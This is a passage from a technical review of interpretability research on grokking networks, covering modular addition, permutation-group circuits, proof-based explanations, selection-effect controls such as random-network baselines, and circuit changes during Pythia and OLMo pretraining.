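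In a follow-up paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock doesn't arise in practice. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' networks, grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency and examined the neurons' values before ReLU. In a true Clock, these values would place all pairs with the same sum at the same point on a circle. In both networks they instead filled a disc, as the Pizza's midpoints do, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. Neurons in the supposed Clock also responded most strongly when a was close to b, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as the mark of a Pizza.

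The paper includes a theorem that rules out the Clock, but the theorem assumes that every neuron receives one wave in a plus one wave in b, so the waves in a + b that the Clock needs are missing from the start. The case against the Clock therefore rests on the measurements. These are impressive, but the size of a signal isn't a measure of how much the network depends on it. If a head gives a an attention share of ½ + s and b a share of ½ − s, its output comes from

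½(Eₐ + E_b) + s(Eₐ − E_b)

where Eₐ and E_b are the embeddings. The first term is the Pizza's midpoint. The second contains products of waves, because s itself depends on a and b. Nanda and colleagues' own description of attention thus already includes the Pizza's first step. The disc could account for nearly all the variation while the smaller term still affects the scores, which might explain why Zhong and colleagues measured such different gradients in the two networks. Removing only the s term and measuring the loss would test this.

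### Matrices or cosets

The dispute over permutations began with *A Toy Model of Universality*, in which Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer to combine two permutations of five objects. There are 120 such permutations, and the result of combining two depends on their order.

Mathematicians can represent each permutation by a matrix, a square table of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network does this in three steps:

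1. The embeddings turn permutations a and b into their matrices.
2. The hidden neurons multiply the two matrices, which gives the matrix of ab.
3. For each possible answer c, the network multiplies this by the matrix that undoes c and adds up the diagonal entries. The total is highest when c = ab.

Nanda and colleagues' algorithm for modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations and the diagonal entries sum to 2 cos(w(a + b − c)).

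The main network was sparse in a basis suited to the task. Almost all of its embedding belonged to two irreducible representations, the basic matrix descriptions of a set of permutations. The sign representation records only whether a permutation takes an odd or an even number of swaps, and the standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. The predicted totals for these two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores. Replacing the neurons with the entries of the product matrix cut the loss by 70%. Deleting the standard representation's product from the neurons raised the loss to 7.55, well above the 4.79 that a network would get by giving all 120 answers the same probability.

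In the network Chughtai and colleagues studied, the separate matrices for a and b accounted for 77% of the variation in the activations of the neurons devoted to the standard representation, while the product of those matrices accounted for only 11%. They showed by ablation that only the product part affected the loss, but they didn't explain how ReLU neurons produce it.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the set-up and found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number. Instead, nearly every neuron took only a few distinct values, and the permutations that gave the same value formed a coset, a set whose members have something in common.

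One of their neurons tests whether the combined permutation moves the object in place 5 to place 1. If the first permutation moves that object to place k, and the second moves whatever is in place m to place 1, then the combined permutation does this exactly when k = m. The neuron assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five possible values of m, and the same numbers with opposite signs to the values of k. If k = m = 2, the inputs are −2 and 2, and they cancel. If k = 2 and m = 1, the sum is 2, so the neuron switches on and lowers the scores of answers that move the object in place 5 to place 1. There are 25 such tests, one for each pair of starting and ending places, and their results together identify the permutation.

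In this design, ReLU loses information, since a negative sum also means "no" but leaves the neuron off. The network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to catch those cases. Stander and colleagues therefore reasoned that replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, because each neuron could then do the whole test. They tried this and other changes on 128 trained networks:

| Change | Average accuracy | Average loss |
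|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Reverse the signs of both inputs to every neuron | 100% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Reverse the signs of one input | 0% | 22.4 |
| Swap the embeddings of the two permutations | 1% | 4.76 |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 3.7 × 10⁻¹³ |

These results fit the coset account, and Stander and colleagues argue that the matrix account doesn't predict the last one. They also showed that Chughtai and colleagues' main observations could arise without matrix multiplication. If a network counts shared cosets, its scores correlate with the diagonal totals, and if its weights are constant on certain cosets, they concentrate on certain representations.

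### Combining the two readings

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had identified real structure. The simplest example uses permutations of four objects. If the objects sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, every permutation is a rotation or reflection of the tetrahedron, which a matrix can describe. Each corner has a height along any fixed direction. If a neuron's weight for each permutation is the starting height of the corner that the permutation moves to a particular place, the weights take at most four values, and each value belongs to one coset. With five objects, the corners become five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space.

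Chughtai and colleagues were therefore right that the matrices are present in the weights, and Stander and colleagues were right that the weights are constant on cosets. But each neuron compares two heights, and the network adds up these comparisons over all pairs of points without ever multiplying one full matrix by the other.

This account also explains a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Their networks learned one representation much more often than another, though both use 4 × 4 matrices. Wu and colleagues worked out that the more common one needs a set of five points, and so 5² = 25 neurons, while the other needs ten points and 100 neurons. Across all the representations, the frequency of learning each one followed the size of its smallest set of points, not the size of its matrices.

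The coset account is weaker as a complete explanation. Many different weights are constant on cosets and cancel in the right places, but some of them wouldn't give good answers. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account couldn't be true, and got results in the same direction. They conclude that interventions can be strong evidence against an explanation but are weaker evidence for it. So even the absolute value result doesn't settle which algorithm the network runs.

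### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues wanted a test that an incomplete explanation couldn't pass so easily. They used an approach from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which turns an explanation into a guaranteed minimum accuracy:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows the algorithm exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer leads the best wrong answer in the idealised network.
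3. Use the trained network's weights to calculate the most by which its lead could fall short of that.
4. Count the input pairs for which the idealised lead is larger than the possible shortfall. The trained network must get these right.

For example, if the idealised lead is 8 and the shortfall is at most 3, the trained network's lead is at least 5. A wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee, but it makes the possible shortfall so large that the guarantee is useless.

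One can always prove a network's accuracy by running it on all 14,400 pairs of permutations, which requires no understanding. A good explanation should therefore give a similar guarantee with less computation. In Wu and colleagues' account, the idealised network's scores have a symmetry that makes the lead the same for every pair, so checking one pair is enough. They trained 100 networks and compared three methods:

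| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
| Check every pair | 100% |
| Coset explanation | 0% |
| Wu and colleagues' explanation | 50.4% |

Using their explanation took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair. The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was at least 95% for 45 of the networks and zero for roughly half. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of the networks departed from their account. In some, the heights didn't all use the same direction, and in others some pairs of points were missing. The guarantee averaged 91.7% for the 55 networks without either problem, though this figure is somewhat flattering because they looked for these problems after seeing which guarantees had failed. The weights of all 100 networks concentrated on single representations and on cosets, so neither kind of sparsity was enough to show that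 the account was complete.

As Wu and colleagues say in defence of the coset account, a zero guarantee doesn't show that an explanation is false. The proof had to assume the worst about everything the explanation left open, and some of these assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. The method is also hard to extend. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* used very small transformers that find the largest of several numbers, and reports that small errors with no pattern add up and weaken the guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs because they reward accuracy and simplicity together. When they succeed, they are better evidence than a good fit or an ablation, because any remaining differences between the network and the algorithm must be too small to change the answer.

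### Structure that predicts behaviour without causing it

A network can contain clear structure that has little effect on its answers. Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network had three main circles in its embedding and three extra ones. Numbers nearly opposite each other on a main circle were close together on the corresponding extra circle, which seemed to make up for the Pizza algorithm's weakness. But the extra circles alone gave only 16.7% accuracy, while the main three gave 91.4% according to the paper's text and 99.7% according to a footnote. The researchers suspect that the extra circles helped early in training and lost their role as weight decay shrank the network. Anyone who inferred the algorithm from the embedding alone would have included a correction that the finished network barely uses.

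*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examines networks that classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. The training data fitted two rules equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing brackets. Under the nesting rule, every closing bracket must also match an earlier opening one. The string "())(" passes the counting rule but fails the nesting rule, so strings like this show which rule a network has learned.

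The researchers had some success predicting which rule a network would apply to unfamiliar strings from its internal structure on familiar ones. Networks with a certain kind of attention head usually applied the nesting rule. But in one version of the experiment, where the networks worked through the string one symbol at a time, ablating these heads did not change the behaviour on unfamiliar strings. The heads might not carry out the rule, and both might result from the same earlier course of training. Alternatively, the heads might normally carry out the rule, and another part of the network might take over when they are ablated.

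So successful prediction doesn't prove that the structure behind the prediction causes the behaviour. This may not matter to someone who only wants to know how a network will treat new data, but someone who edited the heads to change the behaviour would not get the result they wanted.

### When several explanations fit one network

Mechanistic interpretability attempts to work out a network's algorithm from its parts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines whether it is identifiable, meaning that the evidence from a network supports only one explanation. The hand-built network below shows why the evidence may support more than one. It receives two bits, x and y, and classifies them as different if its score is above ¼.

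| Neuron | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|
| A = ReLU(x + y) | +½ |
| B = ReLU(x + y − 1) | −1 |
| C = ReLU(x − y) | +½ |
| D = ReLU(y − x) | +½ |

The score is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal. Neurons A and B can do the task alone by counting the ones and cancelling the count when it is two. C and D can also do it alone, by checking whether either bit is larger than the other. Of the 16 possible sets of neurons, six give the right answer for every input, and the smallest are A with B and C with D. Testing which neurons are necessary doesn't settle which algorithm the network runs either. Deleting B alone makes the network wrong when both bits are 1, so B appears necessary, even though C and D can do the task without it.

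If training removed C and D, only one circuit would be left, so greater sparsity can reduce the number of explanations that fit. Even then, one person could describe the remaining neurons as checking that exactly one bit is 1, and another as checking for "either but not both". These descriptions agree on every input and every weight, so neither is more accurate. The Clock and the Pizza, by contrast, give different scores and fail on different pairs when reduced to one circle. McCracken and colleagues' template is broad enough to cover both.

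A sparse spectrum makes a plain lookup table unlikely and shows which waves or representations to study, but the Clock, the Pizza and hybrids of the two can all have the same key frequencies. For modular addition, the claims that networks with circular embeddings use a few frequencies and produce scores built from cos(w(a + b − c)) have held up well, but the claim that attention does the essential multiplication has not held up as a general rule. For permutations, the networks contain both the representations and the cosets, but they now seem unlikely to perform full matrix multiplication, and the best explanation comes with a proof for only about half the networks.

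## Selection effects in the choice of task, basis, checkpoint and circuit

A selection effect is apparent structure that comes from what the researcher chose to look at or keep. Grokking research is open to such effects because many studies follow a similar procedure, and each step, though sensible, favours clear results. A researcher chooses a small task, trains a network until it generalises, looks for a description in which the final weights are simple, selects the components that stand out, traces them back through earlier checkpoints and illustrates the result with one network.

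| Choice | How it can create or exaggerate clarity | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The researcher already knows a short solution to look for | Draw tasks by a fixed rule and report the failures |
| Basis | Out of many possible descriptions, one looks sparse by luck | Repeat the measurement after relabelling the inputs at random |
| Components | The largest of many random quantities always look large | Compare them with the largest in random weights |
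| Checkpoint | Components that finish large must have grown | Pick the components afresh at every checkpoint |
| Circuit | A search through enough subsets fits some inputs by luck | Score the circuit on inputs the search never used |
| Example network | The clearest run becomes the published figure | Report every run |

### Tasks with a known answer

Researchers know short solutions to modular addition and sparse parity in advance, so they can check their explanations of networks trained on these tasks. But this also makes the tasks a poor guide to how often trained networks contain readable circuits. ARC's researchers had no such solution for their 432-weight network, which they still count as unexplained.

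Researchers have found delayed generalisation on more tasks than they have found readable structure. Nanda and colleagues also saw grokking when they trained small transformers to add five-digit numbers (from 700 examples), to predict the repeat of an earlier stretch of a random sequence (512 examples), and to pick out the only number above 9 from a list (512 examples). The delay disappeared on all three tasks when they used fresh examples at every step. They published loss curves for these networks but no measure of sparsity, though they did attribute the sudden improvement on the repetition task to a type of attention head that other researchers had already identified. Even these tasks have short solutions. For example, ten simple rules are enough to pick out the number above 9.

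Researchers also choose the training settings, as Nanda and colleagues did when they raised weight decay until their p = 53 networks grokked. A network that only memorises has no generalising circuit to look for, and researchers can easily overlook whether its weights concentrated anyway.

### A basis chosen after seeing the weights

Any single list of numbers has only one nonzero component in a basis that includes the list itself, so being sparse in some basis means nothing on its own. Sparsity in the Fourier basis is more convincing for modular addition because the basis follows from the task rather than the weights, and because the same 56 frequencies have to give sparse descriptions of hundreds of neurons.

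Even a little freedom in choosing the basis can make random weights look structured, though. Suppose a neuron has 113 random incoming weights, one per number. Define the power of a frequency as the sum of the squares of its sine and cosine coefficients. A frequency chosen in advance holds 1.8% of the total power on average. But if a researcher reorders the numbers so that the weights run from smallest to largest, the weights rise smoothly, and frequency 1 alone holds about 43% of the power.

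Some reordering is legitimate. Multiplication modulo 7 turns into addition if one lists the numbers as powers of 3, which gives 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. Counting positions from zero, 3 is in position 1 and 2 is in position 2, and their product, 6, is in position 3. Powers of 5 also work and give a different order, but this only renumbers the frequencies without changing their magnitudes. The task therefore fixes how sparse the spectrum looks, and the researcher cannot change that by choosing a different one of these orders.

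### How concentrated random weights look

The largest components of a random spectrum look impressive even in a basis fixed beforehand. The size of this effect is easy to calculate if we assume that a neuron's 113 incoming weights are independent and drawn from the same normal distribution centred on zero.

The Fourier transform turns such weights into independent amounts of each wave, also from a bell curve. Leaving out the constant, there are 56 frequencies, each with one sine amount and one cosine amount. The power of each frequency is then a sum of two squares and follows an exponential distribution. The m largest of n such powers hold, on average, this share of the total:

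share = (m/n) × (1 + 1/(m + 1) + 1/(m + 2) + … + 1/n)

For m = 5 and n = 56, this gives 5/56 × 3.33, or 29.7%. Five frequencies fixed in advance would have a share of 5/56, or 8.9%. Choosing the frequencies after seeing the spectrum therefore more than triples their share in an untrained neuron. Swaroop's measurements fit this calculation. With 48 frequencies, the strongest one in random weights should have about 2.4 times the average magnitude, and his random weights scored between 2 and 3.

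The effect almost vanishes in an embedding spectrum that combines 128 dimensions, like that of Nanda and colleagues. Each frequency's power is then a sum of 256 squares instead of two, so the random differences mostly average out and typical frequencies differ from the mean by only about 9%.

| Random weights | Share of five frequencies fixed in advance | Share of the five largest |
|---|---|---|
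| One neuron | 8.9% | 29.7% |
| Summed over 128 embedding dimensions | 8.9% | About 10.4% |

Chance therefore can't explain the published embedding spectra. In Prakash and Martin's network, three frequencies held 89% of the embedding's squared magnitude after grokking. If their embedding also had 128 dimensions, the three largest frequencies in a random embedding would hold about 6%. Even the 12% that remained after the collapse is about twice that.

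Training makes weights depend on one another, which violates the assumption of independence but doesn't change the conclusion much. If the embedding varied in only four independent directions, the five largest frequencies would still hold only about 18% by chance. A few very large weights wouldn't concentrate the spectrum either, because a single spike is a mixture of every frequency. The more serious problem is that random weights represent a network that has learned nothing, when the interesting comparison is with one that has memorised its training data.

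### Tracing the winners backwards

Choosing components at the last checkpoint affects how their history looks. Imagine 56 quantities that all start at zero and then move up or down at random, with no tendency in either direction. Pick the five that finish highest and average their paths. The average is a steadily rising line, because a random walk that ends at height F after T steps has an expected height of

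F × t/T

after t steps. Halfway through, the eventual winners are on average halfway up. Anyone who plotted only these five would see smooth, gradual growth in a process that contains none.

The same caution applies to the surviving neurons in sparse parity, which were selected for being large at the end of training. Merrill and colleagues compared them with an equal number of random neurons, but those weren't selected for their final size, so the comparison doesn't remove the selection effect. It would be better to pick the largest neurons at an early checkpoint and trace them forwards.

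Selection is less of a problem for Nanda and colleagues, even though they took their key frequencies from the finished network. Restricted and excluded loss measure the effect on the network's answers, and a frequency that had grown large by accident wouldn't help with unseen pairs. In a footnote, they also describe a version of excluded loss that doesn't use the final network. At each checkpoint, it removes each of the 56 frequencies in turn and records the highest excluded loss. They report that the curves look broadly similar but don't show them. The highest of 56 noisy values is always somewhat inflated, but roughly constant inflation wouldn't make the curve rise over time.

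### One network as the example

Published accounts of modular addition lean heavily on a single network, whose scores a weighted sum of five cosines explains to 95%. Nanda and colleagues give the same figure for their other set-ups, so it is possible to see how representative the example was:

| Networks | Variation in scores explained by the key frequencies |
|---|---|
| 40–90% of pairs, p = 113 | 91–99% in five networks, 64% in the sixth |
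| Two layers | 84–92% |
| p = 53 | 89–98% |
| p = 109 | 95–99% |
| Dropout rate of 50% | 86–89% |
| Dropout rate of 20% | 71–74% |

The example is a fairly typical one-layer network, so the choice of run didn't create the result. The exception is a network trained on 80% of the pairs. Its accuracy was above 99.95%, but the researchers found only two key frequencies, which left more than a third of the variation unexplained. For every network except the main one, they selected the frequencies with "nontrivial coefficients" in the weights from neurons to answers, and gave no numerical cutoff. A weaker frequency they left out could account for some of the unexplained variation. Or this network may use only two frequencies, and the formula may fit it badly.

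### Searches that succeed on random networks

There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose 8 neurons out of 1,000. Suppose each set, used on its own, answered yes-or-no questions by coin flip. A given set would match 50 answers with a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁵, so an exhaustive search would still find some 20,000 sets that match all 50. With 100 answers, the expected number falls to about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. The number of possible answer patterns doubles with each extra test input, and a perfect match is impressive only if that number is much larger than the number of circuits the search could have chosen.

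Real searches try far fewer sets, but they use gradients or ablations to move towards a good fit, so the effective number of sets tried is hard to estimate. The active neuron count avoids this problem because it ranks neurons by size and tests at most 1,000 groups. Luck therefore can't explain how Merrill and colleagues' 6 or 8 neurons matched the full network on 100 strings.

The most direct check is to run the same tools on a network that can't contain the proposed mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions. They had tested so many small regions, without correcting for the number of tests, that some were bound to pass by chance. The paper argues that interpretability has a harder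 version of the same problem, and cites earlier studies in which attribution methods, circuit searches and other tools produced plausible explanations of random networks.

The paper tests three tasks, two of them on BERT, a widely studied language model. For the first, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activations, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. At every layer of the trained model, the probe did much better than guessing, but not significantly better than it did on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A probe for parts of speech did better on the trained model than on the random copies, but only in the middle layers.

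The other layers may still contain the information. A random network passes on much of what is in the words themselves, and the probe can pick it up, so the probe's success isn't evidence that the network learned to compute the answer.

The test is simple to apply elsewhere. Run the method on the trained network and on B networks without the mechanism, count how many of the B score at least as well, and calculate

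p = (1 + that count) / (B + 1)

With 20 comparison networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* stresses that the choice of comparison network determines which question is tested. Comparing against random weights shows what the architecture and data supply without training, while comparing against a partly trained checkpoint shows what later training adds.

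Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made this comparison for sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for interpreting language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations using only a few of its very many units at a time (32 in the main experiments). Researchers hope that each unit stands for one recognisable concept.

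To score a unit, a language model writes an explanation of it from passages that activate it. The model is then given passages with some words marked, and uses the explanation to judge which markings are correct. Heap's group did this for the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and for versions with random weights. The trained and random versions often had similar scores, especially in the larger models. Scores were close to chance only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred.

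The autoencoders had probably found structure that was real but uninteresting. A typical unit in the random models responded to one word or a handful of words, while units in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range, which suggests more abstract features. Heap and colleagues suspect that language is already sparse, since most words are rare, and that a random network largely preserves this sparsity. The equivalent in modular addition would be a unit that responds whenever the input a is 5. Such a unit is sparse and easy to describe, but any random embedding would supply it.

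Heap and colleagues note, however, that an earlier study could tell trained from random one-layer transformers by the same kind of score, and that another found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. Their own random models also scored relatively low at the smallest sizes. When a random network scores about the same as a trained one, the score is weaker evidence of learned computation, but this doesn't show that the trained network has learned nothing.

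### A 48-layer network and its controls

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, applied several controls to a much deeper network than usual. They trained a 48-layer transformer on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 97. It saw half of each table for 100,000 steps, and they repeated the runs with five sets of starting weights. (The stated dimensions give about 150 million weights, although the text mentions 1.5 billion.)

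In a network trained on subtraction, the Gini coefficient and inverse participation ratio (IPR) of the embedding's Fourier spectrum stayed low during memorisation, rose sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and stayed high. The Gini coefficient followed the same pattern for p = 53 and p = 113, and even without weight decay, though stronger decay gave higher values.

A third measure estimates how far one could compress the weights:

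1. Sort each layer's weights into four equally large groups by value, and replace each weight by its group number.
2. Cut the resulting table into blocks of 4 × 4.
3. Look up how complex each distinct block is. A block counts as simple if small, randomly chosen programs often produce it.
4. Add up these values, plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of copies of each block.

This total fell over the same interval as the spectrum sharpened. Shrinking all of a layer's weights equally can't lower the total, because the groups depend only on the weights' order. The total does depend on how the neurons are numbered, since swapping two neurons changes which weights share a block without changing what the network computes. But Zhang and colleagues also tracked the effective rank of the weight matrices, roughly the number of independent directions they use. Effective rank fell at the same time,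 and renumbering neurons doesn't affect it.

### Layers the network can do without

To find the important attention heads, Zhang and colleagues copied each head's output from one arithmetic problem into another and measured how far the scores moved towards the other problem's answer. Early on, heads throughout the network had large effects. By step 100,000, most of the heads with large effects were in the first 16 and last 16 layers. Skipping the heads in the middle 16 layers hardly affected accuracy, while skipping early or late ones ruined it.

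The researchers were likely to find some redundancy in a 48-layer network whatever happened during training, because one layer is enough for modular addition. They anticipated this objection and repeated the compression measurement on a two-layer network, where it fell in the same way. The extent of the redundancy is uncertain, however, since an appendix puts the silent stretch at roughly layers 4 to 44.

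The paper also reports that the layers that simplified most had the largest causal effect (R² of about 0.88), and offers this as evidence that simplification matters for the task. Elsewhere it reports that the middle layers simplified most. Together, these results contradict the finding that the middle layers are dispensable, unless the measurements come from different networks. That is possible, since one passage mentions a 12-layer model.

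The paper also includes a simplified mathematical model in which the weights change suddenly from dense to sparse. The model builds in the selection by deleting every weight below a threshold, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the change follows from this design. The timing of the change is also doubtful, because they describe a threshold that rises as data accumulate, whereas their formula for it, √(2β ln n / n), falls once n is 3 or more.

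### What shuffling can rule out

Zhang and colleagues randomly shuffled all the entries of the embedding at step 100,000, and the Gini coefficient of its spectrum dropped to the level of random weights. Shuffling keeps every weight's value and changes only the arrangement, so the high coefficient before shuffling can't come from the sizes of the weights alone. Weight decay therefore didn't produce the result merely by making most weights small.

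The shuffle doesn't rule out much else. It destroys every kind of order at once, so we can't tell from the drop which kind mattered. The drop also doesn't show that the network uses the structure, or that a network that only memorised would lack it. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on random answers, and the compression measure stayed high, which is evidence that fitting the data isn't enough to simplify the weights. But they report this control only for the compression measure, not for the Gini coefficient or the IPR.

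Gentler shuffles would be more informative:

| What to shuffle | What stays intact | What a fall in the Gini coefficient would mean |
|---|---|---|
| All the embedding's entries | The weights' values | The arrangement matters in some way |
| Which number each row belongs to | The distances between the rows | The structure follows the order of the numbers |
| The order of the embedding dimensions | The network's computation, if the next layers follow suit | The measure itself is faulty |

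Zhang and colleagues have a different kind of evidence on the second of these. The embedding formed a loop, and each number's position around it closely matched the number's value. Relabelling the numbers could leave the loop intact but would destroy that match.

The third shuffle exposes a flaw in their printed formula, which applies a Fourier transform across the symbols and then another across the 512 embedding dimensions, which have no natural order. If one wave has the amounts 1, 0, 1, 0 in four dimensions, the second transform gives powers of 4, 0, 4, 0, with a Gini coefficient of 0.5. Renumbering the dimensions so that the amounts become 1, 1, 0, 0 leaves the network unchanged, but the powers become 4, 2, 0, 2 and the coefficient falls to 0.375. The powers add up to 8 in both cases, so summing them over the dimensions before calculating the coefficient would remove the problem.

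The printed formula should give random weights a Gini coefficient of about 0.5, yet Zhang and colleagues describe it as near zero. Summing each frequency's power over 512 dimensions would give about 0.025, which fits their description, so they may have plotted that instead. If so, the curves don't depend on the order of the dimensions.

Two smaller details affect the IPR in opposite ways. The formula runs over all 99 symbols, including the operator and the equals sign, instead of just the 97 numbers. This would lower the IPR of a pure wave of frequency 24 by splitting it almost evenly between two neighbouring frequencies. The formula also uses squared magnitudes, which raises the IPR of two waves with magnitudes 2 and 1 from 0.68 to 0.89. These choices affect the height of the curves more than their timing, and the sharp rise is probably real.

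They also compared the trained embedding with random Fourier features, which are made of waves but aren't learned. The trained network's Gini coefficient was more than three times as high. Random Fourier features are a better control than random weights for showing that training selects a few waves and that the coefficient doesn't just respond to waviness in general.

### A fair test

A fair test has to treat every checkpoint and every network alike, and it needs networks that learned something other than the rule. On addition modulo 113, it could run as follows:

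1. Before training, write down the measures, the bases, the circuit search and the performance a circuit must reach.
2. Train 20 networks on 30% of the table. Train 20 more on the same pairs with the answers shuffled among them, using the same starting weights, optimiser, weight decay and number of steps.
3. Save checkpoints at the same steps in all 40 networks. Run the same search from scratch at each one, using nothing from later checkpoints.
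4. Multiply each network's scores by a single number, chosen so that every network has the same training loss. Then find the smallest circuit that keeps the loss within a fixed margin.
5. Run the search on half of the training pairs and score the circuit on the other half.
6. At each checkpoint, compute the Gini coefficient in the Fourier basis for the numbers in their natural order and for 99 random relabellings.

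Shuffling the answers keeps the number of times each one occurs but removes the rule, so the second group can only memorise. Weight decay acts on both groups for equally long, so any simplification it causes by itself should appear in both. The fourth step is necessary because networks with perfect training accuracy can still differ greatly in confidence. That step can't equalise the test loss, which will differ once one group has generalised. The circuits also have to be scored on training pairs, because other pairs have no correct answers in the shuffled task.

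The relevant measure for each pair of networks with the same starting weights is how much the smallest circuit shrinks between the end of memorisation and the end of training. If it shrinks equally in both, generalisation does not explain the shrinkage. If only the networks with the real answers develop small circuits, and this happens as test accuracy rises, that is strong evidence of a link between compactness and generalisation. If their circuits shrink well before or after accuracy rises, as in the shortest-path network, the two are separate changes. Small circuits in every network, including untrained ones, would suggest a fault in the search.

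A third group of networks, trained on 60% or more of the table, would separate generalisation from delay, because Nanda and colleagues found that such networks generalise straight away. For the basis test, if the natural order gives a higher Gini coefficient than all 99 relabellings, the p-value is 1/100.

Two studies have already done parts of this test. Varma and colleagues trained networks on random answers to compare the size of their weights, and Sivasankar trained 180 networks instead of one. Neither ran a blind circuit search on both kinds of network, which is the most important comparison here.

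Tasks also need to be sampled at random. For example, one could draw 30 polynomials in two variables, train networks to compute them modulo a prime, and report all 30 results. The report would then include any polynomial that a network only memorised, as Power and colleagues' network did with x³ + xy² + y.

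## Language models: ordinary pretraining and training for sparse weights

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. A few model families, including Pythia and OLMo, have public checkpoints from this stage, so researchers can search each checkpoint for the circuit behind a particular skill. Some circuits they have found shrink during training, others gain parts, and many change size with no clear trend.

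### Stable algorithms, changing parts

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights over 300 billion tokens of training. They chose four tasks simple enough for small models. In the best known, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The other three were matching a verb to its subject, matching a pronoun to the gender of a name, and giving a year later than one already mentioned.

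At each checkpoint, they scored the connections much as He, Jenne and colleagues did in the shortest-path network, by comparing a normal prompt with a corrupted one. In the example, the corrupted prompt has Mary giving the drink, so the answer becomes "John". They then looked for the fewest top-scoring connections that preserved at least 80% of the full model's performance.

The nodes in these circuits are whole attention heads and layers of neurons, so even a small circuit can contain thousands of neurons. Circuit size sometimes stayed stable during training and sometimes fluctuated a lot, with no clear pattern by model or task. If something like the cleanup in modular addition were common in pretraining, we would expect circuits to shrink after the model had learned the task.

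The 80% requirement is relative to the model's own performance at each checkpoint, so circuits have to perform better as the model improves. If "Mary" leads by 1 point at an early checkpoint, the circuit has to keep a lead of 0.8 points, but if "Mary" leads by 4 points at a later one, the circuit has to keep a lead of 3.2, which may take more connections. This could hide some shrinkage in the circuits while the model is still improving, though less so once performance has levelled off.

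The parts of the circuits also changed. In Pythia-160M, one attention head began copying the correct name after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head stopped supplying the next item in a sequence late in training, just as a different head began to do so. The model's performance stayed fairly steady throughout.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues first worked out how the final model finds the right name. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use that information to steer attention away from it, and a last group copies the remaining name or lowers the score of the repeated one. At earlier checkpoints, the researchers measured how much of the effect at each step of this algorithm came from the expected kinds of head. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last group, and they did not shift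 dramatically once the circuit had formed. An explanation of the algorithm can therefore remain correct while the heads that carry it out change, so a researcher who only traced the final heads backwards would miss the ones that did the same job earlier.

### A grammar circuit that loses neurons

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), which examines how language models match verbs to subjects, is the closest parallel to late concentration in toy networks. The researchers ranked neurons by how much each seemed to support the right verb form, looking only at the subject's position. They then intervened on the highest-ranked neurons to see how many they needed for a given level of control over the verb.

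That number fell during early training, even while performance stayed constant, and levelled off about halfway through. Mostly the same neurons were important at different checkpoints. This suggests that the circuit lost its less useful neurons and kept the rest. In Pythia-160M, by contrast, attention heads replaced one another.

The models could already do the task, so this isn't grokking. It looks more like what happened in the shortest-path network, which generalised first and became compact later. The count covers only neurons at one position, so the rest of the circuit could have grown in the meantime.

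In two Pythia-410M runs, the number of neurons rose substantially instead. Both runs had loss spikes and did worse on benchmarks. This fits the idea that a grammar circuit becomes more compact when training goes well, but two runs are too few to establish it.

### Circuits that gain parts

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) screened a checkpoint of OLMo 1B at 10 billion tokens, about 0.3% of the way through training, and found two of the three heads in the final induction circuit. The third joined later. This growth may be less meaningful than it sounds, because heads that join late are often close to the cutoff for inclusion, and a small change is enough to bring them in.

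*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a clearer case of a model gaining new parts during training. The task is to work out from examples in the prompt which labels to use. OLMo-2 1B could copy a repeated label at the first checkpoint tested, after 21 billion tokens. Somewhere between 315 billion and 839 billion tokens, it mostly stopped giving a label when no label in the prompt was repeated. It never learned to retrieve the right label from the item's class, but OLMo-2 7B could do this with 67% accuracy by 630 billion tokens.

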